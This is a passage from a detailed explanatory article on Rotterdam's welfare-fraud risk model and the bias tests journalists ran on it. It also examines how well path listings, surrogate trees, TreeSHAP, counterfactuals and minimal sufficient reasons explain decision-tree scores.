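All of these figures are averages or rates over thousands of people, so they can hide reversals like the example claimant's. Suppose an office ran the two-copy test on the example tree with four people, one for each row of the birthday table. With everyone at 29, the average score would be 0.45 and the tree would flag two of the four. With everyone at 30, the average would be about 0.34 and it would flag one. The office could correctly report that being under 30 doubles a person's chance of a flag, but the one person flagged at 30 is the example claimant, who was not flagged at 29. Similarly, an average gap of 0.018 between women and men is compatible with some women getting lower scores than they would have had as men.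 The test gives each person two scores, so an auditor can detect such cases by counting how many scores rise and how many fall.

For inputs with many possible values, the journalists tested selected exact values. For days at the current address, which the example tree also uses, they tried 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They avoided ranges because a tree splits at an exact value, which a range might straddle. In the example tree, which splits at 365 days, the first four values would all fall on the same side, so this test would show that the score changes somewhere between 100 and 1,000 days, but not where.

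Other inputs could not sensibly change alone because the record would contradict itself, for example by listing two children for someone marked as not a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies by reading the city's code and examining the data, and they changed the linked inputs together.

### Sara and Yusef, one characteristic at a time

The model's 315 inputs have too many combinations to test, so the journalists used the single-factor results to build profiles of people they expected to score high. The most suspicious version of Sara had children, a last or current relationship of two years, and 500 days of financial difficulty. Mothers with money problems were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics. When the journalists changed everyone in the data to a 28-year-old mother with this profile, over 28 percent scored above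 the cut-off, compared with 10 percent before any changes.

For Yusef, they set the district to Delfshaven, where nearly 70 percent of residents have a migrant background, gave him three roommates and lowered his Dutch proficiency. The average score reached 0.544, and more than 16 percent of the records were above the cut-off. A migrant mother, a profile combining the two, was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

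These results came from giving everyone in the training data the same few characteristics. The journalists also estimated how one person's rank on the city's list would change as they added characteristics one at a time. They created a hypothetical recipient with the most common values in the training data and made a copy for every combination of the characteristics in a profile. They scored the copies and ranked each one among 30,000 simulated recipients, whose scores they drew at random from a normal distribution with the average and spread that the city had reported.

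Changing one characteristic at a time makes the model's behaviour easy to follow, but the size of each step can depend on which characteristics changed before it. Readers will naturally attribute each step to the latest change alone, which can mislead them badly. Suppose the claimant in the example tree turns 30 and moves to a new address in the same week. The score rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and an official wants to know how much of the increase is due to each event.

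| Order of the changes | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday, then move | birthday: +0.25 | move: −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Move, then birthday | move: +0.30 | birthday: −0.20 | +0.10 |

In one order, the birthday raised the score and the move lowered it, and in the other the reverse happened. Both rows are correct, and the tree provides no grounds for preferring either. Averaging them gives 0.025 for the birthday and 0.075 for the move, which add up to the right total but match neither row. The order matters because age and address interact. If a recent move had the same effect at every age, each change would affect the score by the same amount in either order.

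In Rotterdam's model, the amount attributed to gender also depends on the order of the changes, though the difference is tiny on average. When a childless man is changed into a mother, gender adds 0.022 if it changes first and 0.018 if parenthood changes first. Sara's profile covers four characteristics (gender, parenthood, relationship history and money), which can be changed in 24 orders. The journalists scored every combination, so they had the numbers for every order, but they had to pick one for a story that changes the characteristics one at a time.

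Even without interactions between characteristics, the same rise in score can move a person up the ranking by very different amounts. If scores are normally distributed, most people are near the middle, so a small rise there overtakes far more of them than the same rise near the top. In an invented example, 30,000 people have an average score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Going from 0.50 to 0.52 moves a person up about 2,400 places, while going from 0.70 to 0.72 moves them up about 265. A characteristic will therefore seem to matter less if it is changed late in the sequence, when the person is already near the top, even if it adds the same amount to the score. That later change may still move the person into the top tenth, the only part of the ranking that led to an investigation.

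A safer way to present such a profile is to show the scores or ranks at the start, at the end and after each change made on its own from the start, which gives six numbers for Sara. The presentation would also state that the effects of the single changes need not add up to the total change.

### Missing labels and unlikely people

The training data that the city disclosed by accident did not include the labels showing which people investigators had marked as "yes fraud". Without them, the journalists could show that the model gave women higher scores than otherwise identical men, but they couldn't check whether women in the data had broken the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. A model can treat men and women equally in the two-copy test and still have different error rates for them, or the reverse.

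The labels would not have settled the question anyway. Some past investigations had started from anonymous tips, while others were themed investigations of a whole group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips were better than themed investigations at finding violations, and more of the women had been investigated because of tips, the model would have learned to associate women with fraud only because of how the city had chosen whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports offers this as a hypothetical, since it did not know how the city had selected each person.

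Because the training data is skewed, its scores tended to be higher than those of Rotterdam's actual recipients, so a cut-off set at the top tenth of the training data is too high for the real population. Using an estimate of the real cut-off raised the share of migrant-mother records flagged from over 26 percent to nearly half. The journalists tried several cut-offs and got broadly similar results, so the direction of the gaps is more trustworthy than their exact size.

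They also repeated the tests on artificial records, generated to have the same statistical patterns as the training data, and mostly got similar results. This was a sensible check that the findings did not come from testing the model on the records it was trained on. But it is weak evidence that the findings hold for the wider population, because artificial records modelled on a skewed dataset will be skewed too.

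The two-copy test has its own weakness, because it can create records of people who are unlikely to exist. If it makes everyone the parent of a young child, that includes people over 60. The 130 dependencies ruled out contradictory records but not improbable ones. A tree still scores improbable records, since every record leads to some leaf. If the example office changed everyone's age to 19, a person who had spent 25 years at one address would get 0.30, like any other settled young claimant. An average over many such records partly measures how the model scores people the city will never encounter.

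Finally, the tests covered only the version used in 2020 and 2021. About 70 percent of its inputs were also in the 2017 and 2018 version, but the city retrained the model every year, so an earlier version might have had different gaps. Others have since examined the same model through a public interface, *rotterdam risk score*, and in academic work such as Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*.

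### The city's reply

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had led to similar conclusions, that it had changed the selection of inputs four times before giving up the model in 2021, and that the model could never be entirely free of bias. The city now considered the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have trouble reading and writing. Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, said the city had released the model partly to learn from what outsiders found.

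The city could have found some of this sooner. Its code included a script for checking whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scorers. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

Work on a replacement had begun at the end of 2021. According to the privacy assessment, the city wanted a "glass box" model so that it could explain an individual's score. It wanted to train the model only on people it had chosen at random and investigated, and it planned to leave out any input with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics included age, which was by far the most important factor in the old model.

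Checking inputs one at a time can miss the same problem as reading one path. Two inputs might each correlate only weakly with a person's origin but together identify it quite well, and trees are good at finding such combinations. The city had planned a further check that might have caught this. Before using the new scores, it would compare the people selected with all recipients. If 40 percent of recipients were women, for example, about 40 percent of those selected should be too.

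Even with these changes, the city concluded in its risk assessment that the new model would be hard to explain both fully and briefly to the average Rotterdammer. In September 2023 the city told the council that it had paused development. It had already gone back to choosing people for re-examination at random, which can be explained in one sentence.

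## Rotterdam's 500 trees: what happens when every path is shown

After Rotterdam gave up its model, a public website let anyone run it. A visitor fills in a form with all 315 inputs, translated from Dutch, and clicks "Run Model". The site runs the city's own model, not a simplified copy, and shows the path those inputs take through each of the 500 trees. The visitor can view the paths as diagrams or read them as one long text.

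The site's maker, who worked with Lighthouse Reports, cared more about giving people full access to the model than about explaining it, and wanted to expose its complexity rather than simplify it. Few public bodies would want a decision letter to do that, but the site is a good test of what readers gain from seeing every decision path.

### About 160 reasons for one score

One diagram shows the path of a hypothetical person who had a first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days (about twelve and a half years) and has fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results". After further questions, the path ends at a leaf with the value 0.0066. Showing this person's path through every tree would take another 499 diagrams.

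The text version puts "because" in front of every condition. A sample result for another record has about 160 conditions and ends with a risk score of 0.6661. Its reasons include an age between 47.5 and 64.5, more than 170.5 words written by a social worker, more than 0.5 missed meetings and more than 25.5 outgoing phone calls.

Some conditions are hard to interpret even one at a time. "Gender is False" doesn't tell a reader whether the person is a man or a woman. The person also seems to live both outside Rotterdam and in its Noord and Charlois districts. Some of the district inputs may count past addresses, but a reader couldn't know that.

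People exploring a model's rules take in far less than this. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2024) note in *DeforestVis* that users of an earlier tool for doing so almost never examined more than two conditions at a time.

The form may be more useful than the text. Without seeing the 500 paths, a visitor can run a record, change one answer and run it again to see how far the score moves. The journalists did much the same with whole copies of the training data.

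### How 500 leaf values become one score

Gradient boosting normally adds up the trees' values on a scale called log-odds. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when the score is 0.50, positive when it is higher and negative when lower. Every record starts with the same value, usually the log-odds of the share of past cases with the fraud label. About half of Rotterdam's past cases had that label, so the starting value would have been close to 0.

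The software then builds the trees one at a time. Before each new tree, it works out how far off the current score is for every past case. Under the formulas that Versluis gives, the error comes to the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for no fraud) minus the score. A fraud case with a score of 0.90 has an error of 0.10, and one with a score of 0.30 has an error of 0.70. The next tree groups the cases so as to predict these errors, and the software adds a fraction of the tree's prediction to each record's total:

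$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$$

Here $F_m(x)$ is the total for record *x* after *m* trees, and $h_m(x)$ is the correction that tree *m* predicts for that record. The learning rate, ν, is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps each tree's influence small. The product $\nu h_m(x)$ is the value in the leaf. After the last tree, the software converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F_{500}(x)}}$$

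The example tree's 200 past cases of people under 30 show how small leaf values can get. Suppose these cases all start with a score of 0.50, the learning rate is 0.01, and the first tree splits them at 365 days. Investigators had found fraud in 60 of the 100 recent movers, so the errors in that group add up to 60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5 = 10. The software divides this by the group's total of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 100 × 0.25 = 25, and gets 0.4. Multiplying by the learning rate gives a leaf value of 0.004.

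In the single tree, the leaf for the same people holds 0.60. In the boosted model, the first tree raises their score only from 0.500 to 0.501, and later trees reduce the remaining error a little at a time. These steps are deliberately small. In *Generalized Boosted Regression Models*, the manual for the widely used R package gbm, Ridgeway (2026) says that learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 usually work and that smaller rates typically need more trees.

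If Rotterdam's leaf values are log-odds, the leaf of 0.0066 moves a score of 0.50 to 0.50165, or about a sixth of a percentage point. They probably are log-odds, because the model runs in R, and according to R Documentation's *predict.gbm*, gbm uses that scale by default for yes-or-no outcomes. Lighthouse Reports also describes a model that combines the leaf values and then scales the result. If the model instead added the values directly to the score, the leaf would move it by 0.0066, but some totals could fall below 0 or rise above 1.

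One leaf changes a score very little, but it can still matter in a ranking. In the earlier invented example of 30,000 people with an average score of 0.50, a leaf of 0.0066 would move someone with a score of about 0.63, near the edge of the top tenth, up about 80 places. Together, 500 positive leaves of that size would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.96.

### What the long text settles, and what it can't

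With up to nine questions in each of its 500 trees, the model has up to 4,500 questions. A record reaches only the questions on its own paths. If a nine-question tree branches evenly, each path has three or four questions, so one person's 500 paths might contain 1,500 to 2,000 answers. The text is shorter than this because it appears to combine all the conditions on the same factor. If one tree divided people at age 30 and another at 25, the example claimant's age entry would be "25 or over and under 30".

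If the text keeps the tightest limits from all 500 paths, anyone who meets every condition must have the same score as the person described. Their answers would match at every question on every path, so their record would reach the same 500 leaves, whose values add up to the same total. Any factor missing from a complete list was on none of the person's paths, so all the missing factors could change together without affecting the score. The text may not keep all the tightest limits, though, because the sample's 17-year range for age looks surprisingly wide for the model's most important factor.

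But a reader can't tell from the list which conditions mattered. The list leaves out the leaf values and uses the same "because" for every condition, whether it moved the score a lot or hardly at all. A factor can even appear on many paths and have no overall effect. Suppose missed appointments appear on 200 of a person's paths, and a different answer would add 0.005 on half of them and subtract 0.005 on the other half. The changes would cancel out, but the list would still give missed appointments as a reason.

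Printing the leaf values next to the conditions wouldn't fix this. A leaf value belongs to the whole path, so the reader would still have to decide how much of it to attribute to age and how much to the address. The reader would also need the values of the leaves that the person scored didn't reach, which would add thousands of numbers to the explanation. Developers therefore usually replace the paths with something shorter, such as a surrogate tree, a list of feature contributions or a counterfactual explanation.

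### One small tree in place of 500

A surrogate tree is a small tree trained to imitate a more complex model so that an office can show it in the model's place. The developer runs many records through the complex model and then trains the small tree on the model's answers instead of the real outcomes. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of records for which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[T(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

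Here *T* is the surrogate tree, *f* is the complex model, and the bracket is 1 when they give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

Each split in a surrogate tree divides the records, so deeper questions depend on fewer and fewer of them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, solve this problem by generating more records. Their method first estimates how each fact is distributed in the training data. Before adding a question, it generates artificial records that meet every condition on the path so far, runs them through the complex model, and chooses the split that leaves the model's answers least mixed, as measured by Gini impurity. The complex model can label as many records as the method generates, so the developer never runs out.

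They tried this on a random forest that classified patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, using 384 facts about each patient. They showed 46 graduate students a 31-box surrogate tree and a rule list, a series of "if" statements that a reader checks from the top until one applies. The students saw the two formats in random order and answered five questions about each. Some questions asked how the explanation would classify a given patient, and one asked which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target.

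The students did better overall with the tree, although it was much larger than the rule list. The biggest reported difference was on a question about which parts of the explanation applied to patients taking arthritis medication. With the tree, 91 percent answered correctly, compared with 65 percent with the rule list. On the four questions that could be checked against the random forest itself, the tree gave the right answer to all four and the rule list to three.

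All the students had a background in machine learning, so we can learn little from the test about benefit claimants or caseworkers. The random forest also performed poorly, scoring 0.24 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses real cases or raises false alarms. A surrogate with high fidelity to such a model would reproduce its poor predictions without showing readers that they are poor.

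The surrogate did help uncover a mistake, though. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree checked for a series of unrelated complaints, such as a fungal nail infection, and gave a low-risk result if the patient had any of them. A physician who looked at the tree suggested that patients with these complaints had probably seen a doctor in the past year and received advice about diabetes. Patients with no recent visits might have been at high risk without knowing it. A hospital that followed the model could therefore have withdrawn preventive help from patients with the complaints, some of whom still needed it.

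A ranking of the factors by importance would have missed this, because none of the complaints in that part of the tree was among the random forest's 40 most influential factors. Abdominal pain, for example, had a very slight positive correlation with high risk among all patients (0.008) but a negative one among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098). The surrogate tree showed the interaction, which someone with enough medical knowledge could recognize as odd.

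A surrogate can still mislead the person whose score it is supposed to explain. Suppose an office replaces the example tree with a smaller one that has just two questions:

```
Age under 30?
├─ yes → At this address under 365 days?
│         ├─ yes → flagged
│         └─ no  → not flagged
└─ no  → not flagged
```

The original tree's split thresholds divide claimants into eight groups by whether they are under 30, have been at their address for under 365 days, and have missed fewer than 2 appointments. The surrogate agrees with the original in seven of the eight groups, so its fidelity is 87.5 percent if the groups are equally large. The exception is people aged 30 or over with at least 365 days at their address and 2 or more missed appointments. The example claimant joins this group on turning 30. The office would then flag the claimant but send a diagram in which nobody of that age is flagged.

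Overall fidelity doesn't show where the errors are, so a surrogate should come with a separate fidelity figure for each leaf. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) describes a tool that provides these figures. In the example, the leaf for people aged 30 or over would have a fidelity of only 75 percent. A caseworker who saw that figure would at least know not to rely on the diagram for the claimant, but still wouldn't have the right explanation.

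A larger surrogate tree makes fewer mistakes but soon becomes too big to read. When Di Castro and Bertini imitated three models trained on credit data, trees with 101 to 113 boxes matched the models in 94 or 95 percent of cases, and complete agreement took between 271 and 353 boxes. Even 95 percent would be poor for letters explaining individual results. If a surrogate were wrong about 5 percent of Rotterdam's 30,000 welfare recipients, 1,500 people would receive an explanation that contradicted their result.

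Chatzimparmpas and colleagues try to keep surrogates readable by using many trees with only one question each and adding up their weighted votes. Each factor's effect can then be shown separately, which makes the surrogate easier to summarise but also means it can't represent interactions. Ridgeway likewise notes that a boosted model with one level of questions is purely additive.

Such a surrogate could never fully match the example tree. Among people with 2 or more missed appointments, the tree flags young recent movers and older settled people, but not young settled people or older recent movers. In a points system, the two flagged groups would have the same combined points as the two unflagged groups, because each pair contains one "young", one "older", one "recent" and one "settled". If both flagged groups reached the cut-off, at least one of the unflagged groups would reach it too.

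Surrogates can also vary between runs. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same random forest and compared them in pairs. On average, 52 percent of the corresponding questions matched when the method generated 2,000 records for each question, and 67 percent matched when it generated 20,000. With an older method and 20,000 records, only 25 percent matched. So two offices using the better method to explain the same model could still send out trees that differed in a third of their questions. An office could avoid this by extracting one tree and using it for everyone, but which tree it got would still depend partly on chance.

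### A number for every fact

A feature contribution is a number that assigns part of a person's score to one factor. TreeSHAP, a widely used method for tree-based models, calculates contributions that add up to the difference between the person's result and an average result. It uses Shapley values, which come from a formula in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

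*N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *S* is any group of them without factor *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average result when the factors in *S* have the person's own values and the others vary as they do in a comparison group. The formula adds factor *j* to every possible *S* and takes a weighted average of the resulting changes in *v*.

This is the same as changing the facts one at a time in every possible order and averaging each fact's effect on the score. For the claimant who turned 30 and moved house in the same week, averaging over the two orders gave Shapley values of 0.025 for the birthday and 0.075 for the move.

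With 315 factors there are about 7 × 10⁹⁴ possible groups, far too many to calculate one by one. TreeSHAP avoids this by handling each tree separately. A factor that doesn't appear in a tree contributes nothing to that tree's output, and a tree with nine questions can involve at most nine factors. TreeSHAP uses the leaves of each tree to calculate each factor's exact contribution to that tree's output, then adds up the factor's contributions across all the trees. For a gradient boosting model, the totals are normally in log-odds, so an office would have to convert them before telling someone how many points their age had added to their score.

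The calculation is exact, but its result depends on whom the claimant is compared with. The table gives two sets of contributions to the example claimant's score of 0.30. The first compares the claimant with the eight equal-sized groups of claimants, and the second with one person aged 40 who has been at the same address for 1,000 days and has missed no appointments.

| Compared with | Starting score | Age | Address | Missed appointments | Final score |
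|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight groups | 0.3938 | −0.0313 | −0.1000 | +0.0375 | 0.30 |
| the 40-year-old | 0.20 | −0.075 | 0 | +0.175 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the address has the largest effect and lowers the score. In the second row, it has no effect, because both people have been at their address for more than 365 days. Both rows are correct, but an official who prints one without naming the comparison group gives the claimant an incomplete explanation.

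Both rows also show missed appointments raising the score, although the claimant's path contains no question about them and the score would be 0.30 whether the claimant had missed 3 appointments, 30 or none. The contribution is positive because the formula also combines the claimant's missed appointments with other people's ages, and missed appointments do raise the score for older people. A claimant who saw "+0.175" would probably decide to attend the next appointment, which is harmless, or ask the office to correct its attendance records, which would not change this score.

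A list of contributions also hides interactions, since each factor gets only one number. The example claimant's contributions don't show that a year at the same address counts in a young person's favour but can count against an older person. Other versions of the method calculate separate contributions for pairs of factors, but 315 factors make 49,455 pairs.

### A change that would have altered the result

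Software can generate a counterfactual explanation without showing a tree or dividing up the score. It searches for the smallest change to a person's record that would move the result across the cut-off. For a flagged person, the search is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{score}(x') < c,$$

where *x* is the person's record, *x′* is an altered version, *d* measures how different the two are, and *c* is the cut-off. Much depends on how the developer defines *d*. It might count the facts that change, measure how far they move, or give some facts a higher cost because people can't easily change them.

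The example claimant is 30 years old and has a score of 0.55. Three possible explanations of that score each change only one fact. The score would be 0.30 if the claimant were under 30, 0.40 if they had lived at their address for less than 365 days, and 0.20 if they had missed fewer than 2 appointments. All three are true, but the claimant can't get younger or go back and attend the appointments. They could lower the score by moving house, but no sensible official would recommend that.

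The Rotterdam model produces much longer explanations. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) tried a published counterfactual algorithm on it and got explanations that changed up to 70 of the 315 inputs. They call these explanations highly impractical. Telling someone to change 70 facts about their life would be little better than giving them the 160 reasons.

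The small leaf values help to explain why so many facts might have to change. The sample score of 0.6661 is a total of about 0.69 in log-odds. Lowering the score to 0.50 would mean removing that whole total, which equals about 105 leaf values of 0.0066 each. One fact can affect many leaves, so fewer than 105 facts would normally have to change. But if no single fact has much influence on a person's score, any explanation of how to cross the cut-off has to include changes to many facts.

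Buszydlik and colleagues report only the maximum, so typical explanations may have been shorter. A different algorithm might also produce shorter ones, for instance by penalizing every additional fact. That would not necessarily make the advice usable, because many of the model's inputs describe the past, such as the length of a relationship, or record what officials did, such as the number of phone calls they made.

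The formula also needs a fixed cut-off, which Rotterdam's ranking didn't have. A person could make every recommended change and still end up in the top tenth because other people's scores had fallen. And because the city retrained the model every year, advice based on one year's trees could be wrong the next.

### Would explanations have made Rotterdam's system safer?

Besides examining counterfactuals, Buszydlik and colleagues asked which dangers in Rotterdam's system could have been reduced by even the best possible explanations. Using a method from safety engineering, they mapped who was supposed to control each part of the process, then looked for actions that were missing, badly timed or unsafe. Their map includes consultants who record information about recipients, teams that select and re-examine people, and the unit that handles complaints.

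They found five types of hazard and concluded that explanations could reasonably reduce two of them. They don't say explicitly which two, but their discussion suggests they mean mistakes in interpreting the scores and unreliable handling of complaints.

Staff were supposed to intervene when the model's selections looked wrong. They could easily exempt a whole group of people from re-examination, but recognising a bias was much harder without knowing how the model worked. A surrogate tree, a chart of how factors interact or a set of typical cases could have helped. The researchers think each has limits. A surrogate can never be completely faithful to the model, and staff could chart only a small fraction of the possible interactions. The researchers also ask why a city that was satisfied with a readable surrogate would need the unreadable model. The reason would probably be accuracy, but Rotterdam's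 model was not very accurate.

For complaints, the researchers suggest telling recipients what they could do to get a lower score, such as attending appointments or reporting changes on time. They think this could give recipients some control over the process and indirectly encourage them to complain. That seems optimistic because, as Huang and Grote point out, advice about next time takes the past decision for granted. The researchers add that people would need human help to understand a complex decision and exercise their rights.

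The other three hazards start outside the model's calculations. One is poor data. Some of the 50 most important inputs were subjective or had no clear connection with the purpose of the checks. An explanation might prompt officials to think about an input, but deciding whether it is acceptable takes legal and practical judgement, which an explanation can't provide. A reader of the public website, for example, doesn't have to understand gradient boosting to wonder why the number of words a social worker wrote should count towards a fraud score.

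Another problem was secrecy about how the city selected people. Neither the recipient nor the official at a re-examination interview knew whether the model had made the selection, so even a perfect explanation would have been of little use in the interview. The model also selected people for only 22 percent of investigations in 2019, and recipients selected in other ways would have needed a different explanation.

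The last hazard was repeated investigation. A finding of no fraud should make an official trust a recipient more, but some people were re-examined several times while the model was in use. If a person's record and the trees stay much the same, the score will too. The city could have used a higher cut-off for people it had recently cleared, but the researchers think an administrative rule would be simpler and easier to account for. For example, staff could check how often the city had already investigated someone before sending another invitation. Drawing the person's 500 paths would only show why the model had selected them again.

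A simpler type of model would not have removed these problems either. The researchers argue that, with 315 inputs, most recipients could not follow even a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight. Recipients would still not have been told that a model had selected them, and their scores would still have been based on the same doubtful information.

This was a desk study based on public documents, and the city's welfare department declined an interview. The researchers had to assume some of the connections on their map, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn it differently. Splitting or merging hazards would change the count of two out of five, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement. The reasons behind the count matter more. They are strongest for the three hazards that explanations can't address, because the researchers assumed ideal explanations, so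 a better method wouldn't help. For the other two, the study shows only that explanations might have helped. The researchers didn't test any explanations with Rotterdam's caseworkers or recipients, and the one kind they tried on the model changed up to 70 facts at once.

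## Why the path on display may not be the reason for the result

Rotterdam's model produced far more paths than anyone could read. A single tree gives each person only one path, but some of the conditions on it may make no difference to the result. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows how to find such conditions and argues that most trees contain them. An office that prints the whole path may therefore be giving people reasons that had no effect on their result.

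### Dropping one condition at a time

A hypothetical 45-year-old claimant has missed 2 appointments and moved house 100 days ago. In the example tree, this claimant's path is "30 or over, 2 or more missed appointments, under 365 days at this address". It ends at a score of 0.40, which is below the cut-off of 0.50, so the office does not flag the claimant. If the claimant had missed no appointments, the score would have been 0.20, and the office still would not have flagged them. The missed appointments are a redundant condition, meaning one that an official could drop from the path without changing the yes-or-no result.

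A minimal sufficient reason is a set of conditions that guarantees the result by itself, but no longer does so if any one of them is left out. In symbols, a set of conditions *S* is sufficient for a result *r* if

$$\text{for every record } x:\quad x \text{ meets all the conditions in } S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{result}(x)=r,$$

and it is minimal if no smaller set within *S* is also sufficient. Minimal doesn't mean shortest. Finding the shortest possible reason is a much harder computing problem.

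The test checks the conditions on the path one at a time. It removes a condition and goes through the tree again using only the conditions that remain, following both branches wherever those conditions don't determine which one to take. If every leaf it reaches gives the same result, the condition is left out permanently. Otherwise, it is put back.

For the 45-year-old, dropping the missed-appointments condition leaves two possible scores, 0.20 and 0.40, and neither leads to a flag. Dropping the age condition makes a score of 0.60 possible, and dropping the address condition makes 0.55 possible. Either score would lead to a flag, so both conditions have to stay. The minimal sufficient reason is that the claimant is 30 or over and has been at the address for under 365 days.

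This reason is correct today, but the claimant would probably also like to know that the address condition will stop holding in another 265 days. If the two missed appointments are still on record then, the score will rise to 0.55 and the office will flag the claimant. A condition is redundant only while the others hold, and some of those change just because time passes.

### The cut-off changes the reason

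If the office lowers its cut-off from 0.50 to 0.35, it will now flag the 45-year-old claimant, even though the claimant's path and score stay the same. The table shows which scores are possible when only some of the path's conditions are kept.

| Conditions kept | Possible scores | Result at cut-off 0.50 | Result at cut-off 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, missed appointments | 0.40, 0.55 | could be either | **always flagged** |
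| age, recent move | 0.20, 0.40 | **never flagged** | could be either |
| missed appointments, recent move | 0.40, 0.60 | could be either | **always flagged** |
| age | 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 | could be either | could be either |
| missed appointments | 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | could be either | could be either |
| recent move | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | could be either | could be either |

At the lower cut-off, there are two minimal sufficient reasons. One combines age with the missed appointments, and the other combines the missed appointments with the recent move. The missed appointments, which were redundant at 0.50, are now part of both.

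The test finds only one of these reasons at a time, and which one it finds depends on the condition it tries to drop first. If the software tries to drop age first, it succeeds, and the letter will list the missed appointments and the move. If it tries to drop the move first, the letter will list age and the missed appointments. An office that would rather not mention age could set its software to try dropping age first, and the letter would still be true.

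Explaining the exact score of 0.40, however, requires all three conditions. Without the age condition the score could be 0.60, without the missed appointments it could be 0.20, and without the address it could be 0.55. The full path is therefore the right explanation for a caseworker who sees the score, or for an office that ranks people by score, as Rotterdam did.

A minimal sufficient reason can even include a fact that isn't on the path. At a cut-off of 0.30, the office would flag the example claimant, who is 29 and has missed 3 appointments. Being under 30 is enough to guarantee the flag, since both leaves for people under 30 have scores of at least 0.30. Having missed 2 or more appointments is also enough, because nobody who has missed that many can score below 0.30, whatever their age or address, yet the question about appointments isn't on the claimant's path.

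Izza and colleagues set such reasons aside because they do little to explain why the tree gives this result to the people on that path. That makes sense when the aim is to explain the tree. But the claimant would learn from the second reason that turning 30 won't remove the flag.

### How common redundant conditions are

Some of the strongest evidence comes from optimal sparse trees, which researchers built to be easy to read. A program finds these trees by searching exhaustively for the best balance between few errors and few leaves. Izza and colleagues checked four published by other researchers and found redundant conditions on 55 to 75 percent of each tree's paths. The trees are very small, with five to nine paths each, so this amounts to 18 of 29 paths in total.

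One of the four trees predicts the outcome of games of noughts and crosses from the squares that hold an X. One of its paths has five conditions: an X at bottom right and top right, and no X in the middle, top left or bottom left. Izza and colleagues tried all eight combinations for the last three squares and the prediction never changed, so the two X's on the right are enough to guarantee it.

Another of the trees predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data, a set of US criminal records named after a commercial risk score. One of its paths leads to the prediction that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The absence of juvenile crimes is redundant, because the tree would make the same prediction if the person had committed some. Someone reading the path could easily think that a clean juvenile record had counted against this person.

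A condition can also be too narrow without being redundant. The same path covers people with two or three prior offences, but people in the same age range with four or more get the same prediction through a different leaf, so "two or more" would have been enough. Izza and colleagues point this out but leave widening conditions to future work.

In larger trees, the share of paths with redundant conditions ranged from zero for some datasets to over 85 percent for others. Across 67 datasets, it averaged 32.1 percent when one program built the trees and 46.9 percent when another did. These paths covered 20.1 percent of all possible records for the first program and 37.7 percent for the second, but it is hard to say how many people this would affect because the measure gives a rare combination of facts the same weight as a common one.

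In one very deep tree, trained on thyroid data, a 40-step path was reduced to reasons with five or six factors. Part of that reduction probably comes from merging repeated questions about the same factor, which software for writing out rules already does.

Removing redundant conditions from the first program's trees took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree on a laptop, compared with 70 seconds to build the tree. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of factors, so an office could run the test before printing every letter. The test covers every record that the questions allow, including contradictory ones such as a non-parent with two children, but Izza and colleagues describe a version that can exclude these.

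### Why better training can't remove them

Suppose an office flags anyone who has failed to supply at least one of ten documents. If $x_i$ means that document *i* is missing, the rule is

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_{10}) = x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \dots \lor x_{10},$$

where ∨ means "or". A tree has to check the documents one by one. Whichever it checks first, a missing document settles the result, and a document that is present leaves the same problem with nine documents to go. A claimant whose only missing document is the last one checked will have a path with ten conditions. Nine of them concern documents that are perfectly in order, and the minimal sufficient reason is the tenth.

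Checking the documents in a different order only gives the long path to someone else. Izza and colleagues prove that, for any number of factors, every tree that correctly represents such a rule must contain a path like this. A tree with nothing wrong with it can therefore have a path ten or a hundred times as long as the reason. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey of this field, reports similar redundancy in other types of model often called interpretable.

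Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. This conclusion depends heavily on that definition of interpretability. They counted conditions and did not test whether readers understood the shorter versions any better. Their algorithms are also a fairly good argument for trees, since few types of model let anyone compute an exact reason so quickly.

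### Too many reasons to list

The 45-year-old has two minimal sufficient reasons at the lower cut-off, and an office could print both. This soon becomes impossible with bigger trees. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that one person can have exponentially many. They describe a tree with *n* yes-or-no factors in which every person has at least

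$$\left\lfloor \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{(n+1)/2} \right\rfloor$$

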